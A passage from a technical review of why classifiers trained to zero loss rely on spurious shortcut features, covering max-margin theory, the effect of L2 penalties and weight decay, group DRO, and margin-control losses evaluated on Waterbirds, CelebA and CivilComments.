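One experiment tested the effect in neural networks using two copies of each image in a dataset, one with a shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that disagreed. The agreeing copies were then repeated until they outnumbered the others 10 to 1, which can't create a geometric skew. Networks trained on this dataset were still more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut's size and correlation with the label than networks trained on the balanced one. This was true for a fully connected network on digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

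The failure disappears when neither skew is present. The bound 1/κ − 1 is zero when κ = 1, so the maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut. If the groups are also the same size, the shortcut gets no weight throughout training. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that the two skews probably account for every failure of linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on tasks that meet the five conditions. They expect other causes on harder tasks and in deep networks.

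### Memorising with noise

The geometric argument takes the norms as given, so it doesn't show which datasets let a classifier fit the minority examples with a small norm. Puli and colleagues prove that random noise in the inputs can make this possible. In their model, each input has d coordinates. The stable feature equals the label, which is +1 or −1. The shortcut is B times the label for majority examples and −B times the label for minority examples. The other d − 2 coordinates are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1.

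Suppose that k of the n training examples belong to the minority. The theorem says that constants N₀, C₁ and C₂ exist such that, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the shortcut contributes more to the maximum-margin classifier's score than the stable feature does if

- n > N₀
- k < n/10
- d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n)
- B > C₂·√(d/k).

The classifier then mislabels at least half of new minority examples, because the shortcut outweighs the stable feature and the noise is equally likely to raise or lower the score.

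The proof compares the minimum-norm classifier that relies more on the shortcut with the minimum-norm classifier that doesn't. It constructs the first as in the geometric argument. A shortcut weight of 1/B gives the majority examples a margin of about 1 and the minority examples about −1. The noise then has to add 2 to each minority margin.

In high dimensions, a classifier can use noise to raise the margins of the minority examples while adding little to its weight norm. Suppose its noise weights are 2/d times the sum of the k minority examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label. A noise vector's inner product with itself is about d, so each minority example's margin rises by about 2. Inner products between different noise vectors are only of order √d, so the other margins barely change. The squared norm of these noise weights is about 4k/d, and the whole classifier's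 is about 4k/d + 1/B².

A classifier that relies at least as much on the stable feature as on the shortcut must have a larger norm. Because k < n/10, we can group the k minority examples with 9k majority examples. The average margin of this group must be at least 1. The stable feature and the shortcut together contribute at most 1.8 times the stable feature's weight to this average, and the rest must come from the noise. Averaging over these 10k examples shrinks the noise vector to a length of about √(d/(10k)), so the squared norm of the weights must be at least about 1/(3.24 + d/(10k)).

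For d/k = 1,000 and B = 25, the first classifier has a squared norm of about 0.006, and the second has a squared norm of at least 0.010. A classifier that uses only the stable feature has a squared norm of 1. A classifier in the second group can also use noise, but it has to fit many more examples with noise.

In Puli and colleagues' simulation, with d = 300, B = 10 and a 90% majority, a linear model trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% training accuracy but scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Test accuracy was about 90% on majority examples and 30% on minority ones. Overall test accuracy was still below 50% after 50,000 passes through the training data, when the training loss was around 10⁻⁹. Both features are linear, so a preference for linear boundaries can't explain this result. Puli and colleagues report similar failures with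 an L2 penalty and in neural networks.

This model was not overparameterised. A corollary of the theorem covers such cases, allowing d to be any fixed fraction of n if the minority is small enough. But the constant C₁ in the proof is about 5.6 million, so even with two minority examples, the corollary would need more than 200 million training examples. For the roughly 100 minority examples in the simulation, the theorem would require about 4.5 billion dimensions. The simulation is therefore separate evidence, and it suggests that the failure begins at a much smaller scale than the proof can guarantee.

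Puli and colleagues say their work differs from the work on geometric skew in two ways. First, they prove that the shortcut outweighs the stable feature, whereas the earlier theorem bounds the shortcut's weight without separating the stable feature from the noise. They give a case in which the shortcut's weight is positive and test accuracy is still 100%, as in the row for m = 1. Second, they describe the earlier models as overparameterised, which is true of the random-features experiment, but the earlier theorem doesn't require it.

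The result requires noise coordinates, which the classifier can use to memorise training examples. Ahuja and colleagues (2021) had concluded that training finds only the stable feature when that feature predicts the label perfectly, but Puli and colleagues point out that this analysis had no noise coordinates. The result also depends on allowing margins to differ across examples, so Puli and colleagues propose losses that equalise them.

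### Larger models and imperfect stable features

Overparameterisation isn't necessary for the failure, but it can make it worse. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of different sizes on two image datasets. One was CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the label is hair colour and the shortcut is gender. To counter the shortcut, they weighted each example's loss so that every group had equal influence.

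| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | ResNet10, smallest width | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | ResNet10, wide enough to fit all the data | 0% | above 60% |
| Waterbirds | logistic regression on 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | logistic regression, enough features to fit all the data | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error improved with size in both datasets. Without the reweighting, worst-group error was poor at every size.

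Reweighting helps a small model because the model can't fit every example, so the weights determine which errors it makes. In a large linear model that fits every example, a vanishing L2 penalty selects the maximum-margin classifier whatever the weights, because multiplying an example's loss by a constant doesn't change the margin required for that example.

Their theorem concerns a linear model with one stable coordinate, one shortcut coordinate and N noise coordinates. It makes these assumptions:

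- The shortcut agrees with the label on at least 2,000 of every 2,001 training examples, and there are at least 100 exceptions.
- The stable coordinate is the label plus Gaussian noise with a variance of at least 1, so its sign is wrong at least 16% of the time.
- The shortcut coordinate is much less noisy, with a variance of at most 1/(16·log(100·M)) for M majority examples.
- The noise coordinates have a combined variance of at most M/360,000.

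Then, when N is large enough, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability. With no noise coordinates, a reweighted classifier has a worst-group error below 1/4, but this part of the theorem assumes unlimited data and a noiseless shortcut.

Sagawa and colleagues explain the reliance on the shortcut by counting the examples a classifier has to memorise. The smallest training set that meets the conditions has 200,000 majority examples and 100 minority ones. A classifier that uses the shortcut has to memorise the 100 minority examples, while one that uses the stable feature has to memorise the roughly 32,000 examples on which that feature is wrong. In high dimensions, the noise vectors are nearly orthogonal, so the squared norm of the weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples memorised.

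This explanation assumes that the stable feature is imperfect. In Puli and colleagues' model, the stable feature is never wrong, and the classifier relies on the shortcut because, given the shortcut's scale and the noise, using it requires a smaller weight norm. When the stable feature is noisy, even the best predictor for the training distribution uses the shortcut, so the choice among zero-loss solutions is only part of the problem.

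Two experiments by Sagawa and colleagues show that group imbalance is still a large part of the reason. On synthetic data with a noisy stable feature, larger models had lower worst-group error than smaller ones when the majority and minority groups were the same size. On CelebA, discarding examples until all groups were the same size left 3.4% of the training data but lowered a large model's worst-group test error to 15.1%. Discarding majority examples works where reweighting doesn't because it removes constraints on the maximum-margin classifier, including those that forced a classifier using the stable feature to have a larger weight norm.

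### When every learnable perfect fit fails

The results so far leave open whether another rule for choosing among zero-loss solutions would find the stable one. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) describes settings in which no rule can. The training data come from two environments, such as two hospitals. In both environments, an input is the label times a stable vector, plus the label times θ times a shortcut vector, plus Gaussian noise. θ is 1 in the first environment and another known value, θ₂, in the second. A classifier's robust error is its highest error for any θ between −1 and 1.

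For a given number of examples from each environment and a required normalised margin, which can be as small as one likes, they prove that signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension exist for which three things are true, each with probability at least 99%:

- A simple classifier fits all the training data with a margin.
- Any classifier that a learning algorithm returns from the data has a robust error of at least ½ if it achieves the required margin on every training example.
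- A different algorithm, which doesn't fit all the training data, has a robust error as low as one likes.

The stable vector can classify every training example correctly, so a good zero-loss solution exists. That solution is hard to learn because both vectors point in random directions in a space with far more dimensions than there are examples. Any part of the weights that isn't a combination of the training inputs is almost perpendicular to both vectors and has almost no effect on predictions. The classifier is therefore, in effect, a weighted sum of the training inputs times their labels. To achieve the required margin on the examples from the first environment, it must give them enough total weight, and each of them adds some of the shortcut vector to the classifier.

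The algorithm that succeeds first uses half the data to compute the average of label times input in each environment. It then uses the other half to combine the two averages so that positive examples get the same average score in both environments. If θ is 1 in the first environment and −½ in the second, the combination is half the first average plus the second, which cancels the shortcut and leaves the stable vector. This works only if we know which environment each example came from and θ differs between the two.

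With 1,000 examples from each environment, the theorem requires θ₂ to be above about −0.01, so it doesn't apply if the second environment clearly reverses the shortcut. It holds for every θ₂ only if the first environment has more than about 4,600 times as many examples as the second. The theorem also requires the shortcut signal to be stronger than the stable one, and much stronger if the environments are the same size and the required margin is tiny.

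Wald and colleagues ran simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other. Several existing methods for removing shortcuts worked in low dimensions, but as the dimension grew, they began to fit all the training data and their robust accuracy fell to that of ordinary training. The two-stage algorithm still worked in high dimensions. On Waterbirds, a penalty meant to equalise one type of error across backgrounds stopped helping at about 1,000 features, when the classifier began to fit all the training data. In the two-stage version, the same penalty reduced the gap between backgrounds by an average of 20% regardless of the number of features.

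The four theorems make different assumptions:

| Theorem | Stable feature | Shortcut | More weights than examples? | Classifiers covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nagarajan and colleagues, geometric skew | perfect | two values; minority much cheaper to fit than the whole set | not required | maximum-margin |
| Puli and colleagues | perfect | large scale, small minority | not required | maximum-margin |
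| Sagawa and colleagues | wrong at least 16% of the time | almost noiseless, very few exceptions | yes, by a large factor | maximum-margin |
| Wald and colleagues | noisy, but can fit the training data | stronger than the stable feature, varies by environment | yes, by a large factor | any learned classifier with the required margin |

It can be hard to tell which of these describes a real dataset. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label, as Puli and colleagues' model requires. But the logistic regression in the 2020 experiments took as input random projections of features from a frozen network, and a linear function of these may not be able to capture the bird's shape perfectly.

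*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off for regression between dependence on the shortcut and test loss, so using a shortcut can improve predictions on data from the training distribution. When the stable feature is perfect, the shortcut has no such benefit. The classifier in Puli and colleagues' simulation would score only about 84% on new data from its training distribution, where the stable feature alone would score 100%.

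## Does stronger L2 regularisation improve performance under distribution shift?

The maximum-margin results apply in the limit as the L2 penalty shrinks to zero, but practitioners use nonzero penalties. A larger penalty moves the solution away from the maximum-margin classifier, and can make it rely on the shortcut even when the maximum-margin classifier does not.

The example from the previous section shows this even when the minority points have no incidental detail to memorise. Nine tenths of the points are (1, 3) and one tenth are (1, −3), all with label +1, and every point has a mirror image with label −1. The maximum-margin classifier is (1, 0), which ignores the shortcut. Ridge regression, which minimises the average square loss plus λ‖w‖², gives these solutions:

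| λ | Weights | Shortcut's contribution to a majority margin | Shortcut's contribution ÷ stable feature's | Margin on a minority example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | (0.79, 0.06) | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| 1 | (0.30, 0.17) | 0.51 | 1.70 | −0.21 |
| 10 | (0.07, 0.12) | 0.35 | 5.44 | −0.29 |
| 100 | (0.009, 0.022) | 0.07 | 6.97 | −0.06 |

The classifier gets the minority wrong once λ exceeds about 0.52. Ridge regression shrinks the weights most in the directions where the inputs vary least. If the inputs have an average squared size of s along a principal direction, the penalty multiplies the weights' component in that direction by s/(s + λ). Here s is 9.66 in a direction close to the shortcut and 0.34 in the perpendicular direction, so λ = 1 keeps 91% of the first component and 25% of the second. Without a penalty, the two components' contributions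 to the shortcut's weight cancel. The penalty shrinks the second component more than the first, so they no longer cancel and the shortcut gets some weight.

### Ridge regression with many features

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves that a similar pattern holds for Gaussian inputs with d stable coordinates and d shortcut coordinates. The two parts are correlated, and the target is a linear function of the stable part plus noise. To measure reliance on the shortcut, the paper replaces the stable part of an input with that of an unrelated input, then takes the covariance between the model's output and the original target. This covariance is zero if the model ignores the shortcut. For each row of the table above, it is 0.8 times the value in the third column.

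Without a penalty, and with at least as many examples as coordinates, the covariance is zero on average over the label noise. This is because the least-squares solution equals the true weights plus an error that depends only on the noise, and the true weights on the shortcut are zero.

With a penalty, and with n examples growing in proportion to d, the covariance is close to

θ*ᵀ Σ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ P Σ θ*,

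where θ* is the vector of true weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and P keeps only the shortcut coordinates. The number τ is an effective penalty, defined by

1 − λ/τ = (1/n) · trace[(Σ + τI)⁻¹ Σ].

With unlimited data, τ equals λ, and the formula reproduces the table. With limited data, τ is larger than λ. Suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1. With 2.5 examples per coordinate, λ = 0.1 acts like a penalty of 0.15. With twice as many coordinates as examples, even a λ near zero acts like a penalty of about 1. So setting λ to zero removes the reliance only when there are more examples than coordinates.

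The covariance in the third column rises with λ at first, then falls back to zero because a very strong penalty shrinks the model's whole output. The ratio in the fourth column keeps rising, towards 7.2, so a very strong penalty doesn't make a classifier safe, although it reduces the covariance.

People still use a penalty because it reduces the effect of noise. The paper proves that when the examples outnumber the coordinates, a small penalty always gives a lower test error on the training distribution than no penalty. If the stable coordinates are also uncorrelated with variance 1, and there are enough examples, the penalty with the lowest test error lies in the range where the covariance is still rising with λ. Tuning λ on ordinary validation data therefore selects a model that partly relies on the shortcut. In the paper's experiments with Gaussian data and coloured digits, the test error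 was falling and the covariance was rising at λ of around 0.1. The covariance peaked at λ of about 1 on the Gaussian data and about 10 on the digits.

With label noise of variance 1, the condition for "enough examples" requires 8 examples per coordinate if the stable and shortcut parts are uncorrelated, and about 560 if each stable coordinate has a correlation of 0.8 with one shortcut coordinate. The standard digit dataset has about 30 per coordinate. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the trade-off may well hold with fewer examples.

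The paper also found that reliance on a shortcut depends on how the shortcut varies. In an experiment with photographs of boats and trucks, it spread the backgrounds' variance more evenly across directions, so that a few no longer dominated. At a fixed penalty, this reduced reliance on the background but raised test error on the training distribution, where the background is a useful cue.

Networks behave differently near λ = 0. The paper trained wide two-layer ReLU networks on coloured digits and on the boats and trucks, and these networks still relied on the shortcut with almost no penalty. To explain this, it analyses a random-features model, in which the first layer has fixed random weights and training changes only the second. If the number of random features p is much larger than n, this model's predictions are close to those of linear ridge regression with the penalty

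(2d/μ₁²) · (μ̃²/n + λ/p).

Here μ₁ measures the linear part of the activation function and μ̃ the nonlinear part. The first term remains when λ is zero, so the wide model has a built-in penalty. With d = 400 and n = 2,000, this penalty was about 0.05 for the tanh activation and 0.005 for a nearly linear one. Only the tanh model relied noticeably on the shortcut.

The formula also implies that an explicit penalty matters little in a very wide model until λ is of order μ̃²·p/n, the size of the built-in penalty. The theorem covers only fixed random features and odd activation functions, so it suggests an explanation for ordinary ReLU networks but doesn't prove it.

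### When only the inputs shift

In the example above, flipping the shortcut changes the inputs but not the correct answer for any input, and the best L2 penalty is zero. Under other shifts of this kind, the best penalty can be negative, or larger than it is on the training distribution.

Suppose a target depends on two uncorrelated inputs with true weights 1 and 0.1, plus noise of variance 1. In a training set of 100 examples, both inputs have variance 1. After the shift, they have variances t₁ and t₂. The expected squared error from using the estimated weights instead of the true ones is

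(λ²A + V)/(1 + λ)², with A = t₁ + 0.01·t₂ and V = 0.01·(t₁ + t₂).

A measures the harm from shrinking the true weights, and V the harm from noise in the estimated ones. The best penalty is V/A:

| Variances after the shift | Best λ |
| --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 (no shift) | 0.02 |
| 100 and 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 and 100 | 0.51 |

A shift that amplifies a nearly useless input mostly amplifies noise, so a stronger penalty works better. In the last row, the penalty that was best before the shift gives an error of 0.97, compared with 0.67 for the penalty that is best after the shift. If the labels have no noise, V is zero and so is the best penalty.

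A negative penalty can be best when the model has more weights than examples. Suppose each of ten training inputs has a stable coordinate of ±1, which equals the target, and a detail of size √10 in a coordinate that is zero for every other input. Ridge regression gives the stable coordinate a weight of 1/(2 + λ). As λ goes to zero, the model fits the training data exactly but gets half of each output from the details. If the details disappear after the shift, its outputs are half as large as they should be. A positive λ shrinks them further. A negative λ raises the stable weight, to 2/3 at λ = −0.5 and towards the correct value of 1 as λ approaches −1.

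With a negative λ, the ridge formula still gives a well-defined solution, but that solution no longer minimises the objective. The gain from a negative λ matters for regression but not for classification, at least in this setting, because the outputs have the right sign whenever the weight on the stable coordinate is positive.

### What happens in trained networks

Experiments on networks rarely vary the L2 penalty alone. Kirti and Zylberberg (2026), in *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, compared L2 regularisation with L2 plus a penalty aimed at nuisance variation, meaning changes such as blur that don't affect the class. The extra penalty reduces within-class variation in the network's features along the directions that separate the classes. They trained ResNet-18 networks to recognise eight types of blood cell and tested them on images with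 11 kinds of corruption at five severities.

| | L2 alone | L2 plus the nuisance penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on clean images | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 57.9% | 61.0% |
| Share of the corruptions' effect that falls in class-separating directions | 61% | 16% |

The extra penalty moves the effect of a corruption into directions that the classifier mostly ignores. Kirti and Zylberberg estimated the ten main corruption directions from validation images and removed them from the features of test images. This raised the second network's accuracy on corrupted images to 69.3% but lowered the first network's.

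These results show that a targeted penalty can help when added to a weak L2 penalty, but they provide little evidence about a strong one. The L2 coefficient was 10⁻⁶ throughout, the smallest value that matched an earlier benchmark on clean images. With plain gradient descent at the initial learning rate, the L2 penalty would shrink the weights by about one part in a billion per step.

A second experiment by Kirti and Zylberberg is closer to a test of L2 itself. They tried coefficients from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and kept 10⁻⁴ because it gave the best ordinary validation accuracy. They then trained networks on images with mild changes in colour and brightness and tested them on images with stronger changes. The networks with no penalty lost the most accuracy. This favours some L2 over none, but the shift test used only three networks per condition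 and one nonzero coefficient.

The cleanest test of the L2 penalty comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), which trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. Under the first, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The second also requires the brackets to nest properly. The test strings had equal counts but improper nesting, so the first rule labels them true and the second labels them false.

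The researchers used weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01 with a fixed learning rate and no dropout. They combined each value with one to three layers and two or four attention heads per layer, and trained each combination with 15 pairings of starting weights and data order. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings like those in training.

| Layers | No weight decay | With weight decay |
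| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18 of 30 models look only at the first symbol; the rest count | all 60 models count |
| 2 | a tendency towards nesting, with a wide spread | nesting, more reliably |
| 3 | a wide range of behaviour | a shift towards counting |

Weight decay made the models behave more uniformly, but the rule it favoured depended on the number of layers. Whether this is an improvement depends on which rule the designer wanted. Li and colleagues score accuracy by the nesting rule, so the first-symbol models get about 55% and the counting models about 0%. On this measure, weight decay lowers the average accuracy of one-layer models from about 33% to about 0%, even though it replaces a crude heuristic with a rule that fits all the training data.

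The first-symbol models didn't follow their heuristic on ordinary strings, where it would have failed on half of the negative examples. Most one-layer models seem to have passed through a first-symbol phase during training. Li and colleagues suggest that, unless weight decay removes it, the heuristic's circuit survives in some models without visibly affecting their behaviour on familiar inputs. If this hypothesis is right, a penalty could change behaviour under shift without changing ordinary accuracy.

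Changing only the random starting weights or only the order of the data could also change accuracy on the test strings by more than 90 percentage points.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, came across the effect of weight decay while studying methods that use masks to mark irrelevant pixels in training images and penalise the network for being sensitive to those pixels. One of their datasets, DecoyMNIST, adds a small grey patch to a corner of each handwritten digit. The patch's shade corresponds exactly to the label in training but is unrelated to it in testing.

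The paper that introduced Cert-R⁴ first reduced the share of training images with masks while keeping all other settings fixed. Unexpectedly, worst-group accuracy barely changed for any method that used weight decay. The paper then varied both weight decay and the share of masks. On DecoyMNIST, the accuracy of four methods fell quickly as weight decay moved away from its original value in either direction, but it didn't depend on the share of masks. The paper concluded that weight decay may control robustness in several earlier methods more than the masks do, or that those methods at least need it. Cert-R⁴, the paper's own strongest method, uses no weight decay. Adding some made no difference, and the method failed only when there were no masks at all.

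In their main comparison, Ghitu and colleagues used a plain baseline with no regularisation, and its worst-group accuracy on DecoyMNIST was 22%. The oldest mask-based method, which includes an L2 penalty, reached 85%. Part of that gap may come from the L2 penalty. In a later experiment, they reduced weight decay in proportion to the share of masks, so a drop in accuracy could come from fewer masks or less weight decay.

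In the same ablation, accuracy fell when weight decay was either raised or lowered from its original value, so the results don't support using as much weight decay as possible. Some peak at the original value is unsurprising, because that value came from the best-performing models. Ghitu and colleagues' results on their second dataset, skin-lesion images with a coloured patch, are harder to interpret. They say weight decay plays a huge role in two methods there, citing how little accuracy varied with either weight decay or masks, but little variation with weight decay would more naturally suggest that it had little effect.

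Weight decay could help on DecoyMNIST because the digit probably covers more pixels than the patch. Both features predict the training labels perfectly, but a small-norm solution would then get more of its margin from the digit. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

Barsbey and colleagues compared L2 regularisation with larger learning rates by training ResNet-18 networks on several image datasets with shortcuts. They also varied L1 regularisation, batch size and momentum, and tried two alternative training objectives. Raising the learning rate matched or beat the other changes at combining accuracy under shift, use of the stable feature and compressibility. Adding L1 or L2 regularisation to a large learning rate sometimes improved this combination further. Their main experiments used no explicit L2 penalty and trained every network until it fitted all the training data, so the learning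 rate affected which perfect fit each network reached.

They propose that large steps make the network's outputs grow quickly while it still relies on the shortcut. The network is then confidently wrong on minority examples, which come to dominate the gradient. Suppose one example in 40 belongs to the minority, and the shortcut gives majority examples a margin of k and minority examples a margin of −k. With the logistic loss, the minority supplies about 6.5% of the total gradient size at k = 1 and 79% at k = 5. In support of this explanation, accuracy under shift correlated strongly with the highest share of the loss that minority examples reached during training.

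On this account, an L2 penalty that keeps the outputs small should reduce the influence of the minority examples. But the combination sometimes worked better, which suggests that the penalty also has another effect in these networks.

None of these experiments varied the penalty on a large language model. The largest transformers in the bracket experiment had about 153,000 weights.

### Separating the penalty from other settings

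That other effect could be a change in the effective learning rate. Many of ResNet-18's layers are followed by normalisation, and in those layers the penalty acts through the effective learning rate. Matching the effective learning rates would show whether the penalty on the remaining layers does anything more. The network that Ghitu and colleagues used on DecoyMNIST has no normalisation layers, so this mechanism can't explain its sensitivity to weight decay.

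Stopping time is another confounder, because stopping early resembles using a strong penalty. In the ridge example, gradient descent without a penalty learns the direction close to the shortcut about 29 times faster than the perpendicular one. If it starts from zero and takes very small steps, the minority margin stays negative until the step size times the number of steps reaches about 0.8. Stopping before then has the same effect as a λ above 0.52. Comparing penalties using the best checkpoint of each run instead of the last can therefore give a different result.

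Li and colleagues avoid most of these problems by fixing the learning rate and the number of training examples, and by reporting every run, not just the best. But weight decay might still be changing how quickly a model leaves the first-symbol phase rather than the solution it eventually reaches.

Selecting models on validation data with group labels also makes the penalty's effect hard to isolate. The labels identify which runs do well on the minority, so they provide information about the shortcut that the penalty doesn't. Selection can also make an irrelevant setting look useful. Suppose a researcher trains one network at each of ten penalty strengths, the penalty has no effect, and worst-group accuracy varies across random seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the ten will on average be about 7.7 points above the mean. If the variation reflects real differences between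 the trained networks, much of this gain will persist on the test set. Repeating each setting with several seeds would show that the penalty wasn't the cause. Barsbey and colleagues used at least three seeds per setting in most of their experiments. Puli and colleagues treat the case where even the validation data has no shortcut labels as a separate, harder problem.

### Why a worst-group objective needs a nonzero loss

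Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is an older method that uses group labels during training. It minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss over all examples. In earlier work, Sagawa and colleagues combined it with a strong L2 penalty or early stopping.

The reason is the same as for reweighting. When a linear model can fit every example, both objectives converge to the maximum-margin classifier as the L2 penalty shrinks to zero. They can select different classifiers only if something keeps the training loss above zero.

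In the example with a 90% majority and no incidental details, a strong L2 penalty makes the classifier get the minority wrong under the average hinge loss but not under group DRO. With the average loss, the solution is (1, 0) for λ up to 0.1. Above that, the larger group pulls the weights towards the shortcut, and the minority errors begin once λ exceeds 0.225. With group DRO, the solution gives the shortcut no weight at any λ.

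However, group DRO doesn't solve the memorisation problem. If each minority point also has a detail of size 10, as in the previous section, group DRO with the hinge loss selects the maximum-margin direction at every penalty strength, so it still misclassifies new minority examples.

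## Can a different loss or a different norm select a better solution?

Group DRO changes only the weight of each group in the loss. Other methods change which margins the loss favors, the margin required for each group, or the norm.

### Equal margins instead of large ones

Puli and colleagues start by observing that a perfect stable feature can give every example the same margin. If the feature equals the label, putting a weight of b on it and 0 on everything else gives every example a margin of b. A classifier that uses the shortcut gives majority examples larger margins than minority ones, unless other coordinates make up the difference.

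They prove that when their data model has fewer coordinates than training examples, only one linear classifier, up to scale, has equal positive margins on every example, and it uses only the stable feature. Requiring a margin of b on each of n examples gives n linear equations in d weights. These equations have only one solution because there are more equations than weights and the noise differs from example to example. The sample must include at least one minority example, because otherwise the shortcut is a multiple of the stable feature in the sample.

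With too few examples, equal margins don't rule out the shortcut. In the earlier example with a scratch of size 10, the training points are (1, 3, 0) and (1, −3, 10) with label +1, plus their mirror images, which add no new conditions. Setting both margins to 1 gives only two equations, which can't determine three weights. The maximum-margin classifier, (0.13, 0.29, 0.17), already gives both points a margin of exactly 1, but it misclassifies new minority examples.

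A majority example that also has a scratch, (1, 3, 5), supplies a third equation:

| Classifier | Majority | Majority with a scratch | Minority with a scratch | New minority example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum-margin, (0.13, 0.29, 0.17) | 1 | 1.87 | 1 | −0.74 |
| Equal margins, (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The extra example already has a margin above 1, so it doesn't change the maximum-margin classifier. But if all margins must be equal, the only remaining solution is (1, 0, 0), up to scale.

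Hinge training doesn't generally produce equal margins, because the hinge loss is zero for any margin of 1 or more. The margin of 1.87 therefore adds nothing to the loss. With a vanishing L2 penalty, hinge training gives the classifier in the first row. Without a penalty, gradient descent from zero with very small steps stops nearby, at about (0.12, 0.29, 0.18), where the margins are 1, 1.88 and 1. The square loss penalises margins above 1, and its only minimiser on these examples is (1, 0, 0).

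### Four losses that penalise large margins

Puli and colleagues propose "margin control", a family of losses that fall until the margin reaches a threshold and rise beyond it. They test four, all based on the logistic loss ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)). In the formulas, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), and T, u and λ are positive, user-chosen settings.

| Loss | Formula for margin m | Margin with the lowest loss | At larger margins |
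| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sigmoid-damped | ℓ(m·(1 − σ(m/T))) | 1.278T | rises back towards log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Sigmoid-stitched | ℓ(m) up to u, then ℓ(2u − m) | u | rises almost linearly |
| Log penalty | ℓ(m) + λ·log(1 + m²) | 2.65 if λ = 0.1 | rises like 2λ·log m |
| Spectral decoupling | ℓ(m) + λm² | 1.18 if λ = 0.1 | rises like λm² |

The sigmoid-damped loss shrinks the margin before passing it to the logistic loss. The shrunken value peaks at 0.278T, when the margin is about 1.278T. The paper gives 0.278T as the best margin, but that is the shrunken value. For T = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 at a margin of 0 to 0.56 at a margin of 1.28, then rises back towards 0.69.

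Each of these losses is lowest at a single margin. If some classifier gives every training example that margin, only classifiers that do so minimise the average loss. In the linear data model with fewer coordinates than examples, the only such classifier is the one that uses the stable feature alone. The stitched loss and spectral decoupling are convex in the margin, so a linear model has no bad local minima. The other two losses aren't convex, so this argument doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds the minimum.

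In the linear simulation described earlier, test accuracy was below 40% with the logistic loss and nearly perfect with the sigmoid-damped loss. On similar data, a neural network with standard training did worse than chance after the shift, but reached 100% accuracy with margin control.

Pezeshki and colleagues introduced spectral decoupling in 2021, before the margin explanation, to counter "gradient starvation", in which a feature that the network learns early reduces the gradient for the others. Their supporting theory assumes a special pattern of similarities between examples, and Puli and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in Puli and colleagues' linear model. Spectral decoupling still works in that model because it encourages equal margins.

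### Results from 2023

Puli and colleagues tested the losses on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with toxicity. They compared the losses with standard training and with two methods that train one model and then another. Just Train Twice trains the second model with more weight on examples that the first appears to get wrong. Correct-n-Contrast uses the first model to estimate the groups, then trains the second to represent examples with the same label similarly across groups.

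In one setting, they chose hyperparameters and stopping times by worst-group accuracy on validation data. In the other, they had no group labels and used average accuracy with equal weight for each class. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, with and then without the group labels:

| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
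| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| Log penalty | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| Sigmoid-damped | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| Sigmoid-stitched | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |

All four losses beat standard training in every column, but each figure is an average over only two seeds. For standard training on CelebA with group labels, the standard deviation is 9.4 points, so the two runs must have differed by at least 13 points, which is more than the 10-point gain from the log penalty. Spectral decoupling's 9.7-point gain on Waterbirds is more convincing, because the standard deviations there are 2.4 and 1.4 points.

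On CelebA, removing group labels from the validation data lowers accuracy by 15 points for standard training and by 4 to 11 points for margin control. The two-stage methods generally depend more on these labels, so margin control's advantage over them is clearest when the labels are missing.

The theorem doesn't explain these gains, because the networks were overparameterised and could have had many equal-margin solutions. The researchers suggest that weight decay selects a better solution from those with equal margins than from all those that fit the data. They also suggest that a high learning rate with strong weight decay can crudely control margins, since their best standard run on CelebA had similar losses in the majority and minority groups.

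### Does controlling the margin remove the preference for shortcuts?

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that a bias toward shortcuts can persist even when training controls the margins. They use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of output across the data, and the network learns those with larger eigenvalues faster. For a linear network, the kernel is proportional to the inner product of the two inputs.

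They model the data as Gaussian clusters and prove that directions towards clusters with more examples tend to have larger eigenvalues. These directions can also keep more influence after training has converged. If the cluster centres are perpendicular to one another and of length 1, the square loss gives the direction of a cluster with a share π of the data a weight of size

π / (V + π),

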